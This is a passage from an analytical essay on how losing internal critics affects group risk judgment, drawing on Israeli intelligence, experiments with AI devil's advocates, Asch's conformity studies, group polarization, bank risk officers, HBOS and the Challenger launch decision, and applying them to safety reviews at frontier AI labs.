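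Israel has made the role of assigned critic permanent. After Egypt and Syria surprised the country in 1973, many Israelis blamed the dominance of military intelligence and the lack of competing assessments. According to *7 October* (Bar, 2024), military intelligence then created a unit to challenge its own conclusions. The unit is often called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely".

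The unit's head did warn before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, according to a report by Israel's Channel 12 cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. In the three weeks before the attack, he warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. On this account, the objection reached the right people in writing and in time, and they didn't act on it. But a warning that a confrontation could come soon is much less than a forecast of the assault that followed, which killed at least 1,195 people.

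Real critics also failed to persuade senior officers, so the assigned critic's failure does not show that a real one would have succeeded. Around the same time, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to senior officers that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's answer to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that a young non-commissioned officer wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas rehearsing raids, and that soldiers who watched the Gaza border also raised concerns. Senior officers largely ignored all these warnings.

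These people were junior, and Bar says the review unit also had little influence by October 2023. It had lost officers over the years, and its commander's rank had fallen. Rank may therefore explain more here than sincerity does, but it can't explain everything. CTC Sentinel (2024), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reviewed the public evidence a year later and attributed the surprise to several problems that had built up among politicians and in the intelligence services, rather than to one glaring failure.

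The unit also had the same problem Tomas would have. Its job was to dispute the prevailing view, so readers could not tell from a warning alone whether its officers were alarmed. Four warnings in three weeks should have been striking if the unit normally wrote one or two a year, but much less so if it wrote every week. To judge how badly the leaders erred, one would need to know how often the unit had predicted trouble in years when none came. A lab could avoid part of this problem by having its standing critic state how likely she thinks the report is to be wrong, and by keeping a record of her estimates. If she usually says 10% and one day says 60%, her colleagues will know that something has changed.

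### AI critics

A lab could also give the job to a language model. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections are superficial, and that always opposing the group is awkward. A model has no career to protect and can read every page of a long report. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave an AI devil's advocate to groups predicting risks. The groups' decisions improved, but only under certain conditions.

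The best evidence on accuracy comes from Córdova and colleagues, whose AI facilitator raised the success rate on a hidden-profile task from 33% to 57%. The AI played devil's advocate only part of the time. Whenever someone sent a message, a model scored three possible responses: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative. The system used the highest-scoring one if it scored above 70 out of 100. Arguing for an alternative scored highly when people agreed quickly and nobody objected. Nearly all participants with the AI saw a summary, and most also saw it argue for an alternative, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from those arguments.

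Part of the gain may not have come from better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a group that split two to one in that candidate's favour failed. Groups with the AI were much more likely to end in full agreement, and they sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement, even though the AI was assigned to play devil's advocate. The AI wrote to the whole group in one version and to each member privately in another. Each version succeeded in 26 of 46 groups, but only the public one clearly led members to reveal more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without AI). The private version may have helped mainly by getting groups to agree by the end.

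*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two larger experiments, the second with 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. When a bot took part, participants brought up a wider range of arguments, even if they knew it was an AI. So a critic can broaden people's thinking even when they know it has no beliefs, which is some evidence against Nemeth's account. But these groups didn't have to make a decision, and no boss was present.

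#### Seniors, juniors and a chatbot

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups where three members had power over the fourth. Soohwan Lee and other researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The briefings steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the ambitious one, and everyone knew that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group did one task without AI and the other with the devil's advocate, which was built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and raised a gentle counterargument after every eight messages.

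With the AI, people were more satisfied with the outcome (5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 without it) and with how they had reached it. The juniors' satisfaction rose the most. Their psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt disagreeing, did not change significantly. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions were better.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes another system the same team designed, which would take a junior's private objection, rephrase it and post it as the AI's own. The team expected this to make dissenters feel safer. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 96 people in 24 groups. Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that made only its own counterarguments,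 and half had one that also passed on the junior's objections. Only the juniors knew that the AI was passing on their objections.

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI makes its own objections | AI also passes on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

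The system did the opposite of what its designers had hoped. The juniors expected their opinions to carry more weight when they came from the AI, but saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

This resembles Nemeth's result. The junior actually held the objection, but the system made it look as if nobody did, so the seniors felt free to ignore it. The comparison is loose, because the AI reworded the messages and the juniors' opinions came from a briefing sheet. Only 12 juniors tried the relay. The 2025 and 2026 papers appear to share data, since the juniors' psychological safety with the AI's own objections has the same average and spread in both. The finding that an AI devil's advocate makes juniors more satisfied is therefore probably one result reported twice.

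The relay is a reason for labs to be cautious about using a model to voice employees' doubts anonymously. An employee who is afraid to object could pass her doubts to a model that reviews every draft, and her colleagues wouldn't know they were hers. But they also wouldn't know that a person with years of experience was worried, which might have been the most persuasive thing about the objection. Senior staff at a frontier lab may take an AI's objections more seriously than these participants took GPT-4o's, especially as AI does more of the lab's research.

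### Whether a model can tell which objections matter

An AI critic might well have noticed the time limit that worried Ines. It could read all the test logs, compare the settings with those of earlier tests and point out the difference, and anyone could check whether it was right. If it found 40 possible problems, deciding which two were worth delaying a release for would be harder.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. A model had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

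The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would have agreed on 77%, by taking a randomly chosen researcher's score for each proposal and checking which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The test is small, so each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Someone tossing a coin would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, and if ten models all guessed, at least one would do as well roughly a third of the time. So there is only weak evidence that Fable 5, the best model, beat chance, but fairly good evidence that it did worse than the researchers. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on a set of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. A commenter on the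 forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A low score doesn't prove that a model would be a bad critic. The right answers in TASTE are the ones experts prefer, and Baig and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which experts tend to agree, so a brilliant dissenter who thought the whole field was working on the wrong problems would also score badly. But Ines and Tomas would agree about most proposals, including which ones are hopeless. A critic who can't recognise the hopeless ones will probably also raise many objections that lead nowhere, and her colleagues would soon stop reading them.

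Another reason not to rely on an AI critic alone is that the model reviewing the risk report may be a version of the one the report is about, or come from the same training process, so the two could share flaws. A person would still have to check the critic's work and decide which of its objections deserve an answer. Ines, who had spent years learning where the lab's tests go wrong, would have been the natural choice.

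## What happens to a group after its dissenter leaves

Most of the studies described so far compare groups that have a dissenter with groups that never had one. Ines's former colleagues are in a different position, because they have heard her object and know she is gone. Very few researchers have studied this situation directly. The closest evidence is a seventy-year-old experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people an ally and then took the ally away.

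### Losing an ally

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch describes seating one college student among six to eight others and asking each of them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People doing this task without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students he tested went along with the wrong answers 36.8% of the time. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, stresses that most of their answers were still correct. About a quarter of the students never gave in.

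The students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room also gave the right answers. Asch then tested two ways of ending this support after six rounds.

In one version of Asch's experiment, the ally joined the majority and began giving its wrong answers. Before he switched, 18 of 27 students had been completely independent. Afterward, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. In the other version, the ally left the room for an appointment with the dean, which the experimenters had announced in advance. Errors also rose after he left, but less sharply. Asch plotted both error rates round by round but gave no averages, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

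Asch attributed the difference to the "desertion" itself. This makes sense if the students were using the ally as evidence. An ally who joins the majority after agreeing with you six times gives you a new reason to doubt your own eyes, but if he leaves to see the dean, you can still assume he would have backed you. The deserter also added one more opponent, but this probably mattered little, because Asch found that three opponents produced almost as many errors (31.8%) as larger majorities did.

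Suppose Tomas shares some of Ines's doubts. If she resigns, he can still tell himself that a competent colleague agreed with him. If she stays and announces at the review that she now accepts the 2% estimate, he loses that reassurance. If she has good reasons, he should take notice. But if she is just tired of arguing, her announcement could do more to silence Tomas than her resignation would. This is a point in favour of Bengio's advice to leave, at least for critics who feel themselves starting to give in.

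However, the ally left for an appointment with the dean. Nobody had driven him out, and he missed only the rest of one session. Asch didn't test what the students would have done if the experimenter had thrown the ally out for giving the wrong answers.

In another variation, everyone began by answering correctly, and then the others gradually switched to the wrong answer until the student was alone on the sixth round. The student almost always answered correctly as long as anyone still agreed with him, but he became much more likely to conform once he was alone.

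The other dissenter helped even when wrong. Asch sometimes had one person disagree with the majority by choosing a line even further from the correct length, and the students' errors fell to 9%, about as low as with an ally who was right. A lab might therefore lose something when a critic with absurdly high risk estimates leaves, because her saying 40% lets a colleague say 8% and sound moderate.

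Asch's students could see the right answer, which reviewers of a risk report can't. Many of the students who gave in suspected the majority was wrong and went along anyway. So the experiment mostly shows whether people say what they believe, and is weaker evidence of whether losing an ally changes their beliefs.

### How like-minded groups drift

The people who remain after a dissenter leaves keep talking to one another. When people who already lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up with a more extreme version of their original view, an effect psychologists call group polarization. *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 2019) reports that hundreds of studies across more than a dozen countries have found this effect.

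Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives three reasons why like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Most of the arguments their members hear favour the side the group already leans towards. People who are unsure tend to hedge, and they hedge less when they find that others agree with them. They also want their colleagues to think well of them, so someone who turns out to be less enthusiastic than the rest will move closer to the others' view.

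*Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) models polarization as a way of learning from other people, which can be sound. Five reviewers who each think a model is probably safe should become more confident after comparing notes if each ran a different test, but not if they all relied on the same one, because then they have learned nothing new.

People are also poor judges of how far their own views have moved. The University of Colorado Boulder (2016) describes two experiments on political discussion in which participants became more extreme and underestimated the change. So a review group can't learn from its members whether its views have drifted.

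Smith (1993), in *Minority and Majority Influence in Freely Interacting Groups*, tested whether a dissenter limits this drift. She had 30 groups of five students discuss for about seven minutes whether the United States should make English its official language. The students rated their support from −50 to 50 before and after the discussion.

| Members of the group | Average change among supporters | Average change among opponents |
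|---|---|---|
| Five supporters | 5.0 points further in favour | – |
| Four supporters, one opponent | 0.9 points further in favour | 25.0 points towards the supporters |
| Three supporters, two opponents | 3.2 points towards the opponents | 8.0 points towards the supporters |

Supporters in unanimous groups became more extreme, while supporters who faced at least one opponent did not (p < .025). Smith, Tindale and Dugoni (1996) compare a minority to a rein that holds the majority back even when it can't turn it around. Only 2 of the 70 supporters who faced an opponent changed sides, so a manager who judged the dissenters by how many people they converted would have concluded that they had almost no effect.

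The lone dissenters gave up a lot of ground, though. They began at −25 on average and ended at zero, and five of the ten switched sides. If we average all five members, the groups with a lone dissenter moved 5.7 points in favour, which is slightly more than the unanimous groups did:

(4 × 0.88 + 25) / 5 = 5.7.

The groups with two dissenters moved only 1.3 points on the same measure, because people with an ally gave way much less. A lone critic may therefore restrain her colleagues for a while and then join them, as the deserter did in Asch's experiment. If a lab loses one of its two critics, the other may also resist much less.

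Nobody left any of Smith's groups, so her experiment shows how a group without a dissenter behaves but only suggests what happens after one leaves. The question about English also had no correct answer, so we can't say whether the groups that drifted became less accurate. At a lab, discussion would probably push a group's risk estimate further in the direction its members already leaned, down if most were relaxed about a model and up if they were very worried.

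Sunstein adds that groups polarize more when members like one another, feel they share an identity, or have a rival group to compare themselves with. All three conditions are easy to find at a frontier lab, especially if Zarkesh is right about how Anthropic's staff see their competitors.

### How a workforce becomes more alike

Over several years, departures also change who takes part in the discussion. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that an organisation's character comes from its people, who join and leave through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, managers choose applicants who seem to fit in, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. Each step makes the workforce more alike, even if nobody intends it.

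A modest difference in how often critics and their colleagues leave can greatly reduce the number of critics, even when hiring doesn't disadvantage them. Suppose 20 people in a safety department of 100 think the lab underrates the danger. Each year 30% of these critics leave, compared with 10% of their colleagues, and the lab replaces everyone who goes. One in five new hires is a critic, the same share as in the original department. After five years, only about 10 critics remain, and the number eventually settles near 8. It falls further if worried researchers stop applying because they have read about the departures.

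The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. Jennifer Chatman and colleagues found that how well employees' values fit those of their organisation helps predict whether they leave. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones studied 681 people at five organisations for *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process* (1998). Several personality traits were related to people's intention to leave, but the relationship depended on their organisation and occupation. People who intend to leave don't always do so.

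*Do People Make the Place?* gives weaker support. It compares people who had job offers from the same two organisations and chose differently. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. This comparison tests attraction, and attrition could still make people more alike after they joined.

These studies measured values, needs and personality. Two people with the same personality can disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, so a lab could become more uniform in personality and still keep a wide range of risk estimates. After a public quarrel over safety, when people leave because of their estimates, it seems more likely that the range of estimates would narrow while the mix of personalities stayed wide.

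### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined attrition and polarization into one hypothesis in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists use evaporative cooling to chill a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggests that something similar happens when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy, because the most sceptical members leave first and no longer restrain the fanatics.

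He offered this as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when the facts contradict something they have committed themselves to. Someone who has given away her possessions because she expects the world to end may believe it more strongly when it doesn't. Dissonance makes individual members more fanatical, whereas evaporative cooling can make the group more fanatical on average without anyone changing their mind.

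If the people who leave a group are more sceptical than average, the average belief of those who remain must be stronger. Yudkowsky also thinks the remaining members then push one another further, which may or may not happen. Smith's unanimous groups became more extreme, which supports this idea. But surveys that followed the same people for several years found that those with extreme political attitudes tended to become more moderate.

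Yudkowsky's own evidence is anecdotal. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with a follower, Nathaniel Branden, became public, many of her admirers left with Branden, and those who stayed with Rand reportedly became more fanatical. On a mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a few members insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians quit, and the remaining group shifted to the political left. Cases like these are hard to learn much from, because a group that falls apart after losing its sceptics is less likely to become an example.

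Yudkowsky's best-known case now looks wrong. In 1954 Dorothy Martin told her followers that a flood was coming and that flying saucers would rescue them. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the classic book on the episode, reported that the group believed more strongly after neither arrived, and started recruiting. Yudkowsky pointed out that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and asked whether that person had been one of the sceptics. But *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) reports that Martin took back her prediction, the group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts stopped. So there was no surge of belief for Yudkowsky's theory or cognitive dissonance to explain. This weakens cognitive dissonance more, because the book presented the case as evidence for it.

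To test the hypothesis at a lab, someone would have to record each employee's risk estimate before a wave of departures and ask the same people again a year later. If the group's average fell only because worried people had left, the lab could restore it by bringing in a few outside reviewers with higher estimates. But if those who stayed had also lowered their estimates, the new reviewers would face a more confident majority than the old critics did.

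Yudkowsky concludes that groups should wait to eject someone until well after it seems justified. He argues that once a group removes its most extreme member, someone milder becomes the oddball. Asch's experiment with the wildly wrong dissenter supports this point, and it is better evidence than any of Yudkowsky's anecdotes.

### Silence among those who stay

Some of Ines's colleagues may share her doubts and stop voicing them after she leaves. The management researchers Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue in *Organizational silence* that employees in many organisations widely withhold what they know about potential problems because they have come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or makes no difference.

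*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's summary of the article, explains how these beliefs spread. Employees seldom know why a manager did something, so they work it out together from gossip and partial information. If a colleague criticises a plan and then misses a promotion, some people will conclude that she missed it because of the criticism. As the story spreads, employees come to believe that management punishes critics, whether or not it does. Managers then hear fewer objections and may take the silence for agreement. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could have discouraged dissent in this way even if the company gave the true reason for it.

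Morrison and Milliken proposed a theory, but their figures show only that silence is common. Of the working business students they interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. We can't tell from this whether seeing a critic punished had made them quieter.

*If they can do it, so can I* (Snoep-Delleman, Akkerman and colleagues, 2025) studied 829 Dutch workers who had not raised a complaint for three years. The workers said whether they had seen or heard of a colleague taking a problem to a supervisor, and how the supervisor had reacted. About 70 knew of a case in which the supervisor had suppressed the complaint, for example by bullying or threatening the colleague. Over the following year, all 829 had a problem of their own, such as low pay or stress, and 64% reported it to their supervisor.

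Snoep-Delleman and colleagues found no sign that suppressing a complaint silences the workers who know about it. Those workers thought their own supervisor was less responsive, but they were no less confident in their ability to speak up. Workers who thought their supervisor was unresponsive were also about as likely to report a problem as anyone else.

This is the most direct test of the chilling effect here, and it did not detect one, so the result deserves some weight. But only about 70 people in the test knew of a suppressed complaint, few enough that the researchers could easily have missed a fall in reporting from 64% to 58%.

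The kind of complaint also matters. These workers were deciding whether to speak up for themselves, and someone who is underpaid has a strong reason to do that even if the boss is unfriendly. A researcher who thinks a risk estimate is too low has little to gain personally by mentioning it. Snoep-Delleman and colleagues note that when employees speak up for the organisation's benefit, other studies find that a responsive supervisor makes them more likely to do it. Together, these findings suggest that a dismissal would make colleagues see their managers as less open, which would make those colleagues less willing to dispute a risk report. Nobody has tested both steps on the same people.

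Fear may not be the main reason employees stay silent. SIOP, the American professional society for work psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is more common. Employees who doubt that anything will change see no point in speaking, and some of them leave. So a peaceful resignation could also make the remaining employees quieter. If Ines objected for two years, got nowhere and left on friendly terms, her colleague Tomas has no reason to fear retaliation, but he has seen that objecting didn't work. Protection from retaliation would not persuade him to speak up.

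The lab also loses her example. *You Speak, I Speak*, which reports two experiments and a field study with more than 500 people each, finds that employees are more likely to make a constructive suggestion after seeing a colleague make one. In the Dutch study, workers who had seen a supervisor support a colleague were more confident about speaking up, and confident workers spoke up more, although both links were weak. When a lab's most outspoken employee leaves, her colleagues may therefore speak up a little less, even if nobody feels threatened.

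### Seven reviewers

How much a departure changes a lab's estimate also depends on how the lab combines its reviewers' opinions. Suppose seven reviewers put the chance of a serious incident at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 10 and 20%, and the two most worried then leave.

| How the lab combines the estimates | All seven reviewers | After the top two leave |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the mean | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Takes the median | 2% | 2% |
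| Holds the release if anyone exceeds 5% | Hold | Go |

The median isn't a safer choice just because it stays the same when the two worried reviewers leave. They had no influence on it while they were there either. It would have been 2% even if they had said 2% and 3%. A lab that goes by the typical reviewer's opinion is already ignoring its critics, so its estimate doesn't change when they leave.

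Under the rule for holding the release, the decision changes only when the last reviewer who said more than 5% leaves. If only the reviewer who said 20% left, the one who said 10% would still stop the release.

Losing two of the seven reviewers makes the mean less accurate if the real chance is above about 3.7%, which is halfway between the old and new means, and more accurate if it is below that. For example, the departures move the mean from 5.6% to nearly the right answer if the real chance is 2%, but they leave it far too low if the real chance is 6%.

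An identity from statistics explains why:

squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

The identity comes from splitting each reviewer's error into the error of the group's mean and the reviewer's deviation from that mean. Deviations above the mean cancel those below it, so the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the average squared deviation, which is the variance. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

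| | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is 6%, all seven | 43.3 | 43.1 | 0.2 |
| Truth is 6%, five remain | 18.2 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| Truth is 2%, all seven | 55.9 | 43.1 | 12.8 |
| Truth is 2%, five remain | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

If the true figure is 6%, the typical reviewer is more accurate after the departures, but the group's estimate is much less accurate. The reviewer who said 20% had the largest error of the seven, at 14 points. A manager who checked everyone's record might reasonably want to replace her, even though her error offset those of five colleagues whose estimates were too low. Without her, the mean of the other six would be 3.2%.

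More variance does not by itself make a group's average more accurate. A new reviewer who said 90% would add a lot of variance but even more individual error, and the mean would rise to 16%. Critics improve an average when they are right or when they are wrong in the opposite direction from everyone else. If they are far off and their colleagues are about right, as happens here when the truth is 2%, the average is more accurate without them.

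So far we have assumed that the five remaining reviewers keep their estimates. Suppose the reviewer who said 3%, now the most worried person in the room, says 2% to avoid standing out. Another reviewer has heard why the critics left and lowers her estimate from 2% to 1%. The mean falls to 1.4%, and the median, which did not move when the critics left, falls from 2% to 1%. A lab can choose a rule for combining estimates that withstands the loss of two of them, but no rule will protect the result from changes that the departures cause in the remaining reviewers' estimates.

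### Which losses should matter most

A lab can be most certain that losing a dissenter does harm when she is the only person who knows something, as Ines was. But the lab loses only what she knew, and it can keep much of that by asking her to write everything down before she leaves.

The evidence on losing a sole dissenter comes from experiments, and this loss is harder to repair with a memo. Asch's students became much more likely to conform once nobody agreed with them, and Smith's unanimous groups were the ones that grew more extreme. But losing a dissenter can matter even if another remains. In Smith's experiment, a second dissenter restrained the majority by about as much as the first had (4.1 points each), and dissenters in pairs held out much better than those on their own. Losing a sole dissenter matters less if everyone already discounts that person's views.

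A dismissal that colleagues see could do the most damage, because it can affect all of them, though the evidence for this effect is the weakest. Suppose the critic raised four objections a year, and 50 colleagues each raise two. If the dismissal makes those colleagues 10% quieter, the lab loses ten of their objections a year as well as her four. The Dutch study gives some reason to doubt that people go quiet at all, but it couldn't have detected an effect of that size. For a lab that wants accurate estimates, the colleagues' lost objections are probably the most worrying loss.

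A dismissal can also make the other losses worse, because the critic may have no time to write a memo, and a colleague who agreed with her may be reluctant to repeat her argument.

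## What happened when banks and space agencies overrode their critics

Outsiders can measure how much money banks lose, which makes banks a better test of risk judgment than most organisations. Many banks employ a chief risk officer, whose job includes telling colleagues that a profitable line of business is too dangerous. If internal critics improve judgment, the banks that give this officer the most standing should lose less in a crisis.

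### Risk officers and bank losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies, the parent firms that own banks. These held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each company into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
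- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The study's main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a typical bank, the fall was 4.7%.

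Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better shareholder returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5% to 13% less tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For a typical bank, this would reduce the fall on the worst days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. That reduction is worthwhile but would seldom determine whether a bank survived.

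In ordinary years, the shares of banks with strong risk-management departments did no better than those of other banks, so share prices in 2005 would not have shown any benefit from having risk officers.

A cautious bank may both avoid danger and appoint a powerful risk officer, so these figures don't show that risk officers made the banks safer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that this happens. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk seems to have persisted despite the crisis.

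To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli first compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. The link with tail risk remained. But a bank that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Most banks strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, so Ellul and Yerramilli used the average improvement among other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. That average should not reflect changes in the bank's own caution. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk.

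This works only if the choices similar-sized banks made in 1998–2000 affected a bank's later losses solely through that bank's own risk function. That may not be true, because banks of similar size also face similar rules and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, which seems about right.

When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality, while higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone was clearly related to tail risk. For an internal critic, having a director who understands the warning may therefore matter at least as much as having a senior title.

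The index also measures risk officers' rank rather than their disagreement, so a well-paid risk officer who approves everything would raise a bank's score. Seeing what happens when risk officers object and then leave requires a closer look at a single bank.

### Paul Moore and HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001, when Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland. It grew quickly, partly through property loans and expansion in Ireland and Australia, and failed in October 2008. Paul Moore was its head of regulatory risk throughout 2004, until the bank made him redundant.

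Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had known HBOS was "going too fast" and had told the board to slow down. He compared himself to "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker", according to StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*. He says HBOS got rid of him because he did his job well.

James Crosby, the chief executive at the time, denies this. In *Sir James Crosby’s resignation statement and CV*, he says he asked Moore to leave during a restructuring of the risk department, and that an independent investigation found no merit in Moore's allegations. The journalist Ian Fraser reports that Crosby later denied to another parliamentary inquiry that HBOS had removed Moore "because he was a source of challenge".

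The accounting firm KPMG carried out the investigation in 2005. It interviewed 28 people and concluded that Moore's poor relationships with important colleagues were a key reason for his removal. Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, reviewed the episode in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). They thought HBOS should not have chosen KPMG, which audited the bank and had once employed Moore as a partner. But they found that the investigation appeared comprehensive, and Moore told them he hadn't objected to KPMG at the outset.

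KPMG gave weight to what directors and senior executives said about Moore, and the non-executive directors were outspoken in their criticism. Someone who was merely hard to work with would have received such reviews, but so might someone who had correctly warned them that their strategy was dangerous. The inquiries therefore don't establish why HBOS let Moore go, but they provide much more information about what happened afterwards.

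Moore's superior, Mike Ellis, had retired in October 2004, and Angela Smith, who was in charge of financial and operational risk, left in late 2005. HBOS had lost its three most senior and best-qualified risk staff in little more than a year. Over the next three years, three people held the new post of group risk director, none with a background in risk. KPMG had advised that the director didn't need one if specialists provided support, but the most senior specialists had left. The FCA and PRA thought the bank had inevitably lost expertise and authority as a result.

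The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, called HBOS's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" and said it was weak by "design, not accident". The Commission thought this helped explain why nobody at the top properly checked the divisions that took the greatest risks.

The regulators' figures show where HBOS lost the money:

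| Division | Loans and securities (£ billion) | Losses, 2008–2011 (£ billion) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 258 | 6.6 | 3% |
| Corporate | 123 | 21.9 | 18% |
| International | 62 | 15.5 | 25% |
| Treasury | 79 | 6.9 | 9% |

These figures only partly vindicate Moore. His general warning about speed was right, but his most specific complaint, made to the regulator in December 2004, was that the retail division resisted challenge. He said he had good relations with the other divisions. Retail turned out to be the soundest of the four, and its losses alone would probably not have caused HBOS to fail.

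Peter Hickman, one of the later risk directors, said that the central risk team challenged the retail division much more effectively than it challenged the corporate division. Retail also lost less, which is some evidence that internal critics help. But Retail mostly lent against people's homes, which is usually safer than lending to property developers, so it might have lost less than Corporate even if nobody had challenged it.

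Smith came closer to predicting what went wrong. In March 2005 she told the regulator, then the Financial Services Authority (FSA), that senior managers placed little weight on better risk management within the business. She was satisfied that the controls matched the risks everywhere except in the international businesses, which later lost a quarter of what they had lent. FSA officials mentioned her concerns in a briefing but did little to follow them up. They also noted that she had been a candidate for the risk director's job, and that this might explain why she "came across so negatively".

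The FSA could have checked her claims about the international business without trusting her, though it was reasonable to wonder about her motives after she had lost a promotion. The FCA and PRA say that, in hindsight, her concerns and the FSA's own doubts should have led the FSA to question how far it could rely on the bank's controls.

HBOS's opinion of its risk team improved from early 2006, after the specialists had gone. The chair of the bank's audit committee said that the second of the new directors was the best head of risk he had seen at HBOS. Anyone who asked then would have been told that the bank was managing well without Moore and Smith, but it was still making the sort of loans that would ruin it two years later.

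Even so, the departures can't have been the original cause of the failure. The Commission traces the flawed strategy to the 2001 merger, years before Ellis and Smith left. The central risk team could not veto decisions, and Smith found it difficult to challenge the heads of some divisions while she was there. If she had stayed, HBOS might have estimated its risks more accurately and still made the same loans.

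### Challenger and Columbia

The two space shuttle disasters show that an organisation can keep its critics and still make a fatal decision. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA about launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let hot gas escape. Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). After NASA officials disputed the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed it over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

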